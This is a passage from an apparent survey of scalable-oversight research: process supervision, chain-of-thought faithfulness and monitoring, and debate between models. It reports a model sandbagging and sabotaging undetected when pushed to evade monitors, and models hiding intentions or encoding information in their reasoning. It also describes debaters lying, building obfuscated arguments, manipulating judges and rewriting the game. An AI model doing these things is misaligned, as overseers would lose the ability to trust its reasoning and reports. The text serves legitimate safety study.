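When the system was asked how well participants followed the treatment, 51 of its 64 original errors were claims that the paper didn't mention this, and in all 51 the system had chosen the wrong paragraph. The fix was to judge each paragraph by how low a probability the model gave to the sentence "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". Adding worked examples to the prompt also helped. Other changes that looked sensible did not help, and one of them, a step that reread the selected paragraphs and dropped redundant ones, lowered accuracy on trial arms from 78 to 70 percent.

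The gains are large, but decomposition accounts for only part of them. A short program that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" identified placebo trials with 94 percent accuracy, classifying only about two fewer trials correctly than the full method. However, it described just 10 percent of the placebos correctly. The GPT-3 model could take in only about 4,000 tokens, so much of the improvement came from giving it relevant passages.

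The developers also had the correct answers throughout, and used them to find the failing steps. Ought had said process supervision would matter most when people must judge a process without knowing its outcome, but the developers never had to do this. They did not train a model on judgments of its steps either.

### Step labels against answer labels in mathematics

OpenAI did train on such judgments. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. A fixed model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and people marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. To make the labels more useful, the researchers mostly showed the labelers solutions that the current grader rated highly despite their wrong answers.

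A process-supervised reward model, trained on the labels, estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates to score the solution. If it gives four steps 95 percent and one step 10 percent, the solution scores about 8 percent. An outcome-supervised reward model was trained only on whether each solution reached the right final answer. To compare them, each model chose the solution it scored highest from many solutions to a problem, and a program checked that solution's final answer.

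The reward model trained on step labels chose a correct solution for 78.2 percent of 500 problems from MATH, a collection of difficult mathematics questions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over outcome supervision at about 8 percent. The advantage grew as the reward models had more solutions to choose from. It also held on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams that the model could not have seen in its initial training. On those questions, the step-trained model chose correctly 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for the outcome-trained model and 61.3 percent for taking the most common answer.

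The two large reward models had trained on different solutions, so part of the gap in their performance could have come from the data. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which their best step-trained model labelled solutions in place of humans. They trained small reward models on the same solutions with different kinds of label, and those trained on step labels still performed best at every amount of data. Using the large model to judge whether a whole solution was sound also worked better than checking only its final answer, because the large model could reject solutions that reached the right answer by luck.

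They think step supervision worked better because step labels solve the problem of assigning credit. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error, so learning that another attempt failed conveys much less than learning that the first six steps were sound and the seventh was not. Jonathan Uesato, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues had earlier found similar final accuracy with either kind of supervision on easier school problems. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to having many more step labels.

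The experiment counters the worry that safer methods must perform worse, at least in mathematics. It gives much less evidence on whether step labels make a model safer. The model writing the solutions was never trained against either reward model, so it had no chance to learn to fool one. The labellers could also follow the steps and had the correct final answers beside them, advantages they would lack when judging a transit plan.

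### Whether the stated steps produced the answer

Judging the steps is useful only if the model's answer depends on them. A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, is faithful when it reflects how the model reached the answer. A model may settle on an answer first and then write a plausible argument for it. Ought's way of dividing work offers some protection, because a model answering a subquestion in a separate call can't tailor its reply to a conclusion that isn't in its input.

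Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested this at Anthropic in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. To determine whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore, their system first asked when each band formed. Separate calls to the model returned 1996 and 2004, and a final call, given the original question and both answers, returned yes. The researchers compared this method with ordinary chain of thought and with a version in which the model wrote and answered the subquestions in one continuous text.

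The researchers used two main kinds of test. In one, they planted a mistake in the model's reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed. If it didn't, the model had probably ignored the reasoning. In the other, the user suggested a wrong answer. The model never mentioned the suggestion in its reasoning, so a drop in accuracy meant that something unstated had influenced the answer.

| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions in separate calls |
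|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Answering each subquestion in a separate call made the reasoning more faithful on both tests but lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with chain of thought. Accuracy was still higher than the 79.7 percent the model scored when it saw worked examples in the prompt but answered without written reasoning. Answering the subquestions in one text barely lowered accuracy, but it left the model even more open to the user's suggestion than ordinary chain of thought did. Using separate calls therefore seems to provide most of the protection against that kind of bias. Some of the drop in accuracy with separate calls came from subquestions that made no sense without the original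 question.

The protection is incomplete because the final call still includes the user's suggestion, and the model can follow it regardless of the replies. In a different test, where every example in the prompt had "A" as its correct answer, the three methods performed about equally well. All the results come from one early Claude model and 1,200 multiple-choice questions. Greater reliance on the steps also has a drawback, since a system that changes its answer when someone plants a mistake will also tend to change it when a step goes wrong by accident.

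### Reading the reasoning of models trained on outcomes

Ought's prediction about end-to-end training has largely come true. Today's reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, learn mostly from outcomes. In mathematics and programming, the reward is typically 1 if a checker accepts the final result and 0 if it doesn't. Such rewards are easy to produce wherever a checker exists, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, but they don't show which step succeeded or failed.

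The written steps are still used for monitoring. A second model reads the chain of thought for signs of misconduct, and its verdict usually does not count towards the first model's reward. Developers have reason to keep the two apart because, as Davies and Bearman (2026) explain in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, training that penalises particular content in the reasoning can teach a model to hide its intentions instead of changing its behaviour. This risk also applies to process supervision, because it trains on judgments of the reasoning. Labelling a faulty line of algebra carries little of this risk, but penalising a model for writing that it plans to cheat may remove the only warning of the cheating.

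Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways in which readable reasoning can mislead. First, a model may write a justification for an answer it has already chosen. Researchers can detect this by planting a hint and checking whether the reasoning shows that the model used it. Second, the model may need the extra computation that writing allows, while the words describe something other than that computation. To test for this, researchers alter the text and see whether performance drops as expected. Third, the model may encode information in its exact choice of words, in which case a paraphrase that keeps the apparent meaning should make it perform worse. No leading developer reports tests for all three.

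Developers' reports from 2026 suggest that reading a model's reasoning still works but is getting less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected.

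These tests show what Astra can do when instructed, rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall, and saw no evidence of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text. It still concluded that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. OpenAI ran these tests itself, but its admission deserves weight because a company has little to gain from reporting that its flagship product is harder to supervise.

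Other developers report a more mixed picture, according to the audit by Davies and Bearman. Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models. Its reasoning remained legible, though, and the model had no more control over that reasoning than an earlier Gemini model did, once testers accounted for length. Anthropic's internal audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, but its more powerful models score better. The companies measure these things differently, so nobody can rank their models from the published figures.

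Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) gave models more than 30,000 questions and allowed no written reasoning. They estimate that GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person just over three minutes, and that the task length at which the best models succeed half the time has doubled roughly every year for six years. Their median forecast is that it will exceed seven minutes by 2028, with substantial uncertainty. Many people could solve the fraction problem in three minutes, so a model might work out such an answer internally and then write a tidy solution for the reader.

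A design change could speed this up. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its internal calculations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more reasoning before it writes anything. OpenAI has not definitively confirmed this. Several safety experts told Fortune they were less concerned about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until people could no longer read any of the reasoning. Gizmodo noted that a 2025 paper co-written by OpenAI researchers had called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". With Ought's separate calls, people could still read whatever one call passes to the next, but the more each call works out internally, the less they could learn from those messages about how it reached its answer.

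## How a debate between two models is meant to reveal the truth

A person supervising a model's reasoning step by step must have the time to read every step and the ability to follow it. In debate, a second model looks for the faulty step, and the judge has to rule only on that one. An argument also does not have to reflect how the model reached its answer, because the judge considers only whether the argument withstands the other side's objections.

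### The rules of the game

Irving and colleagues describe a game between two debaters, Alice and Bob:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

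The judge follows instructions in ordinary language, for example to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing. Unlike a debating competition, the game doesn't assign sides, so no debater has to defend an answer it believes is false. It also lets a debater win by refuting a single point, even if the opponent made several others.

The model learns through self-play, debating a copy of itself and adjusting to its wins and losses, as AlphaZero did at Go. Using one model for both sides keeps them evenly matched, since a much stronger debater might tell lies that the weaker one can't refute. People don't have time to judge every debate, so a model that predicts their verdicts judges most of them, as in RLHF. After training, the model can answer without a debate, although a system that acts in the world would need one debate per action during training.

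The method relies on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater who lies will usually lose, and training will push both debaters towards honesty. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting. If it does, they hope that at the game's Nash equilibria, where neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone, both will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that ordinary training can get close to such an equilibrium and produce models about as capable as those trained without safety measures.

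### Alaska or Bali

The main example in "AI Safety via Debate" is the question of where to go on vacation. One model, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Someone who hears only "Alaska" can't tell whether a better destination exists, but most people can compare two. If the judge always compared them correctly, the debate could end after these two answers. Bob would name a better place whenever there was one, so Alice could win only by naming the best one.

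Here the judge first prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which makes Alaska look right. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which makes Bali look better again. A judge who stopped as soon as one side seemed convincing would have missed either the passport problem or the faster service. The debate should therefore continue until one debater resigns because it predicts that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind.

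Neither debater mentions the beaches in Bali or the summer weather in Alaska. All the relevant points and replies form a tree, and a debate follows one path through it. With ten possible statements at each turn, six turns could go a million ways, and the judge would read just one. That path is evidence about the rest of the tree because each debater picked its strongest statement every time. If Alice had known a better objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it. For the same reason, a debater who changes the subject loses. If Alice dropped Alaska and proposed Hawaii on her second turn, Bob should win, because Bali was a good enough reply to her original answer.

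*A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* has the judge decide the whole debate by who was right about the last contested step. Suppose Bob attacks one step in a long argument and the judge finds it sound. The judge then accepts the whole argument without examining the other steps, because Bob could have attacked any of them and presumably chose the weakest. The rule fails if Bob isn't skilled enough to find the weakest step.

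### From checkable answers to alternating moves

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, to estimate how far debate could extend the range of questions a person can judge. They replace the person with a program, H, that labels a statement true or false in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the statement's length, such as its square. They assume the models have unlimited computing power, so the only limit is what H can supervise.

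If H answers questions alone, it can handle problems in the class P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. If a model proposes an answer and H only checks it, H can supervise problems in the class NP. For example, an exam timetable without clashes may be very hard to find, but anyone can check a proposed timetable by looking for clashes.

Checking one timetable does not show whether it is the best possible, but a debate between two models can. Alice proposes a timetable, Bob tries to produce a better one, and H compares the two. Alice wins only if Bob cannot produce a better one. Each extra move adds another "there is" or "for every" to the statement that the game decides.

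| Moves | Alice is right if | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H accepts the question's statement | P |
| 1 | There is an x that H accepts | NP |
| 2 | There is an x that H accepts whatever y Bob replies | Σ₂P |
| n | There is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂, and so on, that H accepts | ΣₙP |
| Polynomially many | The same, with more moves for longer questions | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Another is predicting a physical process over an exponential number of steps, as long as the description of its state stays small. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

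The theorem in the 2018 paper states that any problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer in polynomially many moves. Li, Xun and colleagues point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) that work on alternating Turing machines from 1981 already contained the idea of provers with unlimited computing power convincing a polynomial-time verifier. Irving and colleagues' contribution was to propose using this idea to train models.

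### Counting the primes below 16

A debate about prime numbers shows how a judge can settle a question without doing most of the counting. Six numbers below 16 are prime: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. The rules require her to split the range in half and state a count for each half. Bob says which count is wrong, and Alice then splits that half the same way.

| Disputed range | Alice's count | Alice's counts for the halves | True counts for the halves | Half Bob disputes |
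|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7 and 3 in 8–15 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11 and 2 in 12–15 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13 and 1 in 14–15 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 for 14 and 1 for 15 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

At each split, the judge checks that Alice's two counts add up to her previous count, so she has to give a wrong count for at least one half. After four splits, she is claiming that 15 is prime. The judge notices that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. Alice could have placed the extra prime in another range, but the debate would still have ended with a false claim about a single number. If she answers six and counts honestly, both counts are correct at every split, and Bob can't win.

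Doubling the range adds only one split. A debate about the numbers below 2²⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰ of them) takes 200 splits, and the judge does some addition and tests one number. Bob's job is much harder, because he has to know which half contains the false count. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 10³⁰ steps on a range of this size.

### What the theorem takes for granted

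The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computation and play optimally, and that the judge never makes a mistake. It also lets the designer choose a judge to suit the problem, but in practice the judge is a person with ordinary human abilities. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. Li and colleagues note that without unlimited computation, a dishonest debater can sometimes make an obfuscated argument, which an equally capable opponent can't efficiently refute.

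Later work shows that the judge may need to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analyse cross-examination, in which Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one step he says is wrong. If there are about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob means, and three more to learn Alice's result for that step and the two inputs it depends on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. For a question a million bits long, they give a figure of about 20 bits, which is close to the minimum. A judge whose own check takes more steps may need to read several times as many. The proof still assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and they list tests with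 real language models as an open problem.

The models may also never learn a winning strategy, even if one exists. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know in advance how the judge decides. They get one verdict per question and never see the correct answers.

In one example from Lechner and colleagues, Alice chooses an answer and one of two arguments. The first argument settles the question correctly whatever Bob says, while the second makes the verdict depend on his reply. If Alice starts with the wrong answer and the second argument, and Bob happens to concede, she wins, has no reason to change, and repeats the mistake forever. Judging Bob by his worst-case number of losses does not prevent this, because in the worst case Alice's argument is always unanswerable and conceding is as good a strategy as any. Lechner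 and colleagues recommend counting only the debates that Bob could have won.

They construct a set of problems on which, even with this correction, opposing debaters can be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. They suggest that researchers try training debaters to cooperate. But their cooperating debaters both aim to minimise true mistakes, and developers can't reward this directly when nobody knows the true answers. Irving and colleagues had already considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but worried that the two would agree on a consistent set of lies.

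Lechner and colleagues also find that learning from debate can be very sensitive to a judge's mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where a model learns from one example after another, each wrong label adds about one mistake in the long run. In some debate problems, each wrong verdict can lead the model to make several more mistakes, and that number grows with how hard the problem is to learn. These are worst-case results about artificial problems, so they don't show how often training would go wrong in practice.

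### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Their judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time with six pixels and 48.2 percent with four.

In the debate, both players see the whole image, but the judge doesn't. Each player names a digit, then they take turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time. They can't misreport a pixel, but they can choose pixels that give a misleading impression. After the last pixel, the judge decides which of the two named digits better fits the revealed pixels.

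The researchers had one player argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Both players chose their pixels using tree search rather than a trained model, trying 10,000 continuations before every move and using the judge network to evaluate them. To give the liar the best chance of winning, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded.

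| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar can switch digits | Debate, liar must name a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column has the results for the game as described. In the third column, the liar didn't have to commit to a digit and won if the judge picked any wrong one. Much of the honest player's advantage therefore came from making the liar commit to one digit. Moving second also helped. With six pixels and a liar who had to commit, the honest player won 90.4 percent of the time moving second and 87.4 percent moving first.

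The lies that worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. OpenAI suggested that the rules might be responsible. The obvious way to refute an 8 is to show a black pixel where an 8 would have a white stroke, but players could reveal only pixels that were not black.

### Why the digits say little about people and language

The rise from 59.4 to 88.9 percent does not show how much the opposition between the players helped. With random pixels, the judge chose among ten digits and nobody picked useful pixels for it. In the debates, it chose between two digits, and one of the players was trying to help it. Irving and colleagues did not report the judge's accuracy when a single player chose all the pixels, a result that would have separated the effect of an opponent from that of a helper.

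The judge also differed from a human one. A trained network gives the same verdict every time it sees the same pixels, and the players could test a move on it before making it. People have prior beliefs, lose concentration and respond to tone. The players also couldn't misstate a pixel, whereas debaters who use language can make statements that are false, vague, or true but misleading. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda, called the results promising but asked whether telling the truth would still be easier than lying when statements are hard to check, and whether people could judge debaters who were better than them at persuasion and deception.

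Kovařík and Carey (2019) built a mathematical model of this kind of game in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* and found simple questions on which it fails. Suppose the question is whether ten switches are all on, and they are. Each debater can reveal four facts, and the judge considers every switch equally likely to be on or off. The honest debater shows four switches that are on, while the liar reveals facts about something else. With six switches still unknown, the judge puts the chance that all ten are on at less than 2 percent and sides with the liar.

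The liar wins because it never has to say which switch is off. If it had to name one, the honest debater could reveal that switch and win. Kovařík and Carey think such commitments are probably critical to debate. The prime-counting game works because Alice must commit to a count for each half. They also describe debates in which every new fact reverses the judge's opinion until the end. They suggest treating it as a warning sign if the outcome depends heavily on who speaks first.

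OpenAI also built a website where people could play a version of the game with language. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and discuss it with a judge who can't see it, and each may reveal only one pixel. In an example from the paper, the honest player marks a small rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. The liar says it is a blade of grass next to a dog. The honest player answers that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each new lie has to fit the rest of the picture, and eventually the players disagree about a single pixel, which the honest player reveals. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie successfully once players knew how to play, but the games were informal and they published no scores.

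### Finding the parts of a question

Debate and amplification both explore a tree of smaller questions. Complexity theory describes the class of problems called PSPACE both through games with alternating moves, like debate, and through procedures that repeatedly call themselves on smaller problems, like amplification. In theory, then, the two methods should be able to handle the same problems.

| | Amplification | Debate |
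|---|---|---|
| Who answers a subquestion | An independent copy of the model | A debater with an answer to defend |
| Who finds the decomposition | A person, or a model that imitates one | The debaters |
| What one round of training covers | A question and the subquestions directly below it | One path from the original question to a step the judge can check |
| What the model learns from | The answer that the person assembles | Whether it won the debate |

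The most important difference between amplification and debate is who works out how to break the question down. With the hundred-page design document, the person using amplification has to think of comparing page 12 with page 80, while in debate a model that has found the contradiction can point it out.

In general, debate works only if the right answer has a tree of supporting claims, with every claim at the bottom simple enough for the judge to check. The judge doesn't have to know how to build the tree. With optimal play, an honest debater can defend it wherever the opponent attacks. Amplification needs the tree too, but it also needs the person, or the model that imitates the person, to find the right subquestions at every level. Ought's volunteers had found this the hardest part. In debate, the debaters still have to find the tree, and they may not be able to.

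Debate can also take fewer steps than amplification. If the judge can compare any two destinations, two moves are enough to find the best of a thousand, because Bob needs to name only one better place. An amplification tree that compares two places at a time needs ten levels. Irving and colleagues note that amplification could gain the same advantage by training the model that asks the subquestions to expose inconsistencies in the answers, which would make it more like debate. Debate could be made more like amplification by training the debaters on statements people have written.

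On the other hand, debate is harder for the judge in one respect. The judge has to pick the right winner at every level of skill the debaters pass through, from incompetent to far above human, as *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* points out. In amplification, the copy that answers a subquestion has no opponent to beat and nothing to gain from misleading the person who asked.

### Reasons the idea might fail

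Many of the possible failures that Irving and colleagues discuss concern the judge. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. If Alice starts with a popular falsehood, Bob may have no reply that works, because a debate follows a single line of argument and that line may rest on premises the judge rejects. Taking majority votes, training judges or choosing people with better judgment might help. But the theory implies that debate works only if judges are good enough, and nobody knew whether people were.

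A judge may also have to rule on claims they don't understand. In a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, the last disputed step might be that a certain "free functor" is unique. The debaters agree that it is the "left adjoint" of another functor, that the other functor is unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Someone who knows none of these terms can still see that the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about this, because a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical. They also doubted that a single line of argument could always settle questions that depend on weighing many pieces of weak evidence.

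Chance causes a different problem. Suppose Alice is asked for a typical series of a hundred coin tosses and gives a hundred heads. Bob can't show that any one toss is wrong, since each had an even chance of landing heads, although the whole series has a probability of about one in 10³⁰. He could point out that the total number of heads is implausibly high, but Irving and colleagues did not think such a giveaway would always exist, and they left the problem open.

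Training might not settle on honesty even if honesty is the best strategy. Once both debaters were honest, they could forget how to expose lies because they no longer encountered any. One of them could then start lying again and win for a while. Real training would reach only approximately optimal play, and the paper has no proof that debaters close to the optimum are close to honest. Learning to debate might also take up some of a model's capacity, leaving it weaker than a model trained only to answer questions, and developers might then choose the stronger model.

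Irving and colleagues also acknowledge that training a superhuman system to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. A capable enough debater might manipulate the judge into doing something harmful. They thought a single short sentence was unlikely to do this, so they proposed keeping statements short and relying on the opponent to warn the judge. That protection fails if the manipulation works before the opponent can reply, or if one debater breaks into the software and changes the game so that both always win.

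## Why an honest debater can lose, and the rules written to prevent it

Debate works only if lies are harder to defend than to expose, and Irving and colleagues left that question to experiments. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates between people to find out. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare the problem to hiring a physicist. If a layperson pays the physicist according to how good the answers look, the physicist has little reason to get them right. The team wanted rules under which a layperson could get correct answers from experts, because rules that fail with human experts will probably also fail with a model that knows more than any of them.

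### Physics questions and a judge who knows no physics

Two debaters who understood a question argued about it before a judge who didn't understand it. One defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse answer by any means available. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One problem asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same because a floating object displaces its own weight of water, the air weighs almost nothing, and the meltwater exactly fills the space the cube took up below the surface.

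The team wanted questions whose answers the debaters could explain, not just know. They had trouble with a question about slinkies, the coiled spring toys, because videos showed what the toy does but none of the debaters could find a convincing explanation.

At first the debaters wrote free text, up to 350 characters at a time, and workers recruited online judged the transcripts. These workers tended to rush, but clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer either. The team then set a stricter target. Judges had to be right more than 90 percent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes, because a small improvement over guessing would not have shown that honesty had the clear and systematic advantage the team wanted.

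### What dishonest debaters did

The simplest trick was to avoid the question. In a debate about a floating iceberg, one debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest opponent pretended not to understand and asked a new question. Dishonest debaters could also break up the problem so that each of their claims was true but the claims together pointed to the wrong answer. An honest debater who spent the whole debate attacking this breakdown usually did worse than one who got to present their own case.

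The team responded by dividing debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four claims, using at most 250 characters. Each then objects to parts of the other's argument, and the other debater can concede or challenge each objection. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. To make the test hard, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

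This stopped debaters from changing the subject, but they could still change the meaning of their words. One dishonest argument was that when air escapes from an iceberg in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air inside it. The ice alone does displace more water once the air is gone, but the water level would rise only if that were more than the ice and air had displaced together, and it isn't. The dishonest debater meant the ice alone when defending the claim about displacement, and the ice and air together when defending the claim about overflow. Explaining this switch to a judge in 250 characters rarely worked.

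### Questioning a copy of the debater

The most important new rule was cross-examination. The software saves a copy of each debater when they make a statement, and the opponent can later question that copy. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument came under attack, so it can't tailor its answer to the attack. The opponent can ask the same question several times and show the judge one of the replies.

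In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the liar's copy whether the displacement includes the air. If the copy usually says it means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to overflow. If it usually says ice and air, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If the copy's answers conflict with what the liar says later, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. A liar therefore has to settle on one meaning before knowing which step the honest debater will attack.

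Nobody can copy a human debater, so when an answer surprised the opponent, the debaters instead went back to the statement in question, agreed on what it meant and replayed the debate from there. This depended on good faith. The team also designed, but had not tested, a version in which a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate would answer in the debater's place.

In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. The proof assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. Cross-examination may also make training unstable. A debater needs to give the same answers as its own copies while staying unpredictable to its opponent, which in self-play is another copy. Barnes and colleagues thought this game had no equilibrium.

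The team kept finding problems and adding rules during 2020. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, posted that December, list them.

| Problem | What a dishonest debater could do | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Avoid precise answers and steer away from weak points | Fixed rounds, each about one disputed claim |
| Misleading implications | Make only true claims that mislead when taken together | Debaters can argue about whether the claims support the answer |
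| Unclear truth | Exploit statements that are neither plainly true nor plainly false | The judge decides which answer is better |
| Ambiguity | Choose a convenient meaning later | Cross-examination |
| Looping | Return to the same question indefinitely | Choosing the next topic costs a debater points |
| Overconfidence | Claim 99.99 percent certainty when 98 percent is right | Points for accurate probabilities instead of wins |
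| Linked claims | Rely on two claims that can't both be true when nobody knows which is false | A debater can give the probability of one claim assuming the other is true |

The rule on overconfidence addresses a reasonable way of judging that can reward dishonesty. If a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true, and one debater says 98 percent while the other says 99.99, the exaggerator will look slightly better in 98 cases out of 100. Counting wins therefore favours exaggeration. With a logarithmic score, the exaggerator gains about 0.02 points on the honest debater in each of those 98 cases but loses about 5.3 in each of the other two, so the exaggerator finishes well behind.

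### One false step that nobody can find

None of these rules helps when the honest debater knows an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. Elizabeth Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, both streams would go equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual-motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, to argue that one stream would go farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

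Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument and illustrate it with a very large number that is the product of two primes. Quick tests can prove that such a number has factors, but finding them may be practically impossible. A liar who claims that the number is prime divides the range of possible factors in two and says that neither half contains one. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number. The liar can split each half again, and the honest debater has to guess every time.

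Suppose a false conclusion rests on 100 steps, all necessary, and exactly one is wrong. An honest critic who picks a step at random finds the error 1 percent of the time. Under the team's rules, an argument stands if the opponent can't point out a flaw, so the liar wins 99 debates out of 100, and training strongly rewards such arguments. It would take about 230 separate debates to have a 90 percent chance of catching the error.

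The judge could instead reject any long argument when the opponent says it probably contains a mistake. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument with 100 steps, and the honest debater can't prove otherwise without going through all of them. Checking a few steps barely helps the judge tell a sound argument from one with a single wrong step, because 99 percent of the steps in the flawed argument are also correct. If the judge starts out thinking the two equally likely, finding one random step correct should raise the chance that the argument is sound from 50 percent to only 50.3 percent. After 50 different steps have passed, the chance is 67 percent. Getting above 90 percent takes about 90 of the 100 steps.

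Arguments with some redundancy are much easier to check. If at least 20 of an argument's 100 steps would have to be false to overturn its conclusion, ten random checks would expose a bad argument about 90 percent of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust arguments that are short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. They thought many important decisions could not be justified by either kind.

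### How to build an obfuscated argument

Such arguments need not be rare, because Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for making them. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks another statement, A, that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". The first assertion is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true, so exactly one of them is false, and nobody needs to know which. The liar then defends each assertion in the same way with a new statement. After seven rounds there are 128 assertions, and only one of them is false.

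As far as the team could tell, they had built arguments of this type for all the physics questions they were studying. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the mistakes, so the physics examples are weaker evidence than the logical one.

Honest arguments can look just as long and fragile. An expert often knows an answer through concepts and instincts developed over years, and has to replace each of these with many small steps for a layperson. Barnes and Christiano drew two honest arguments as trees, and each had about 30 claims when it was less than half complete. To side with the honest debater on some of the smallest claims, the judge would have needed to be at least 99 percent confident, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

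If debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, debate drops from the complexity class NEXP to MA, which is roughly the class of problems with a proof short enough to write out and check. The problem also affects amplification, because a person can't always tell a good set of subquestions from one that includes questions the model can't answer without working through the whole tree of subquestions.

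### Making the debater write everything down

If the problem is errors in the unstated parts of an argument, the rules can require the debater to state the argument in full. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves what this requirement achieves. Its motivating example is a model that drafts contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and no expert has time to check every clause of every draft used in training.

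The basic rules are the form of cross-examination already described, in which Alice writes out every step, Bob disputes one, and people judge only that one. If there are 100 steps, Bob examines all 100 instead of guessing. The liar in the factoring example can't enter the debate, because a complete record would have to rule out more possible factors than anyone could write down.

"Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater and the judge both do a limited amount of work. If a task takes T steps, the honest debater needs little more than T steps of work to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not grow with T. The honest debater always wins if people always give the same answer to the same question, and wins at least 60 percent of the time if their answers vary. Developers can make the outcome more reliable by repeating the debate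 and taking the majority result.

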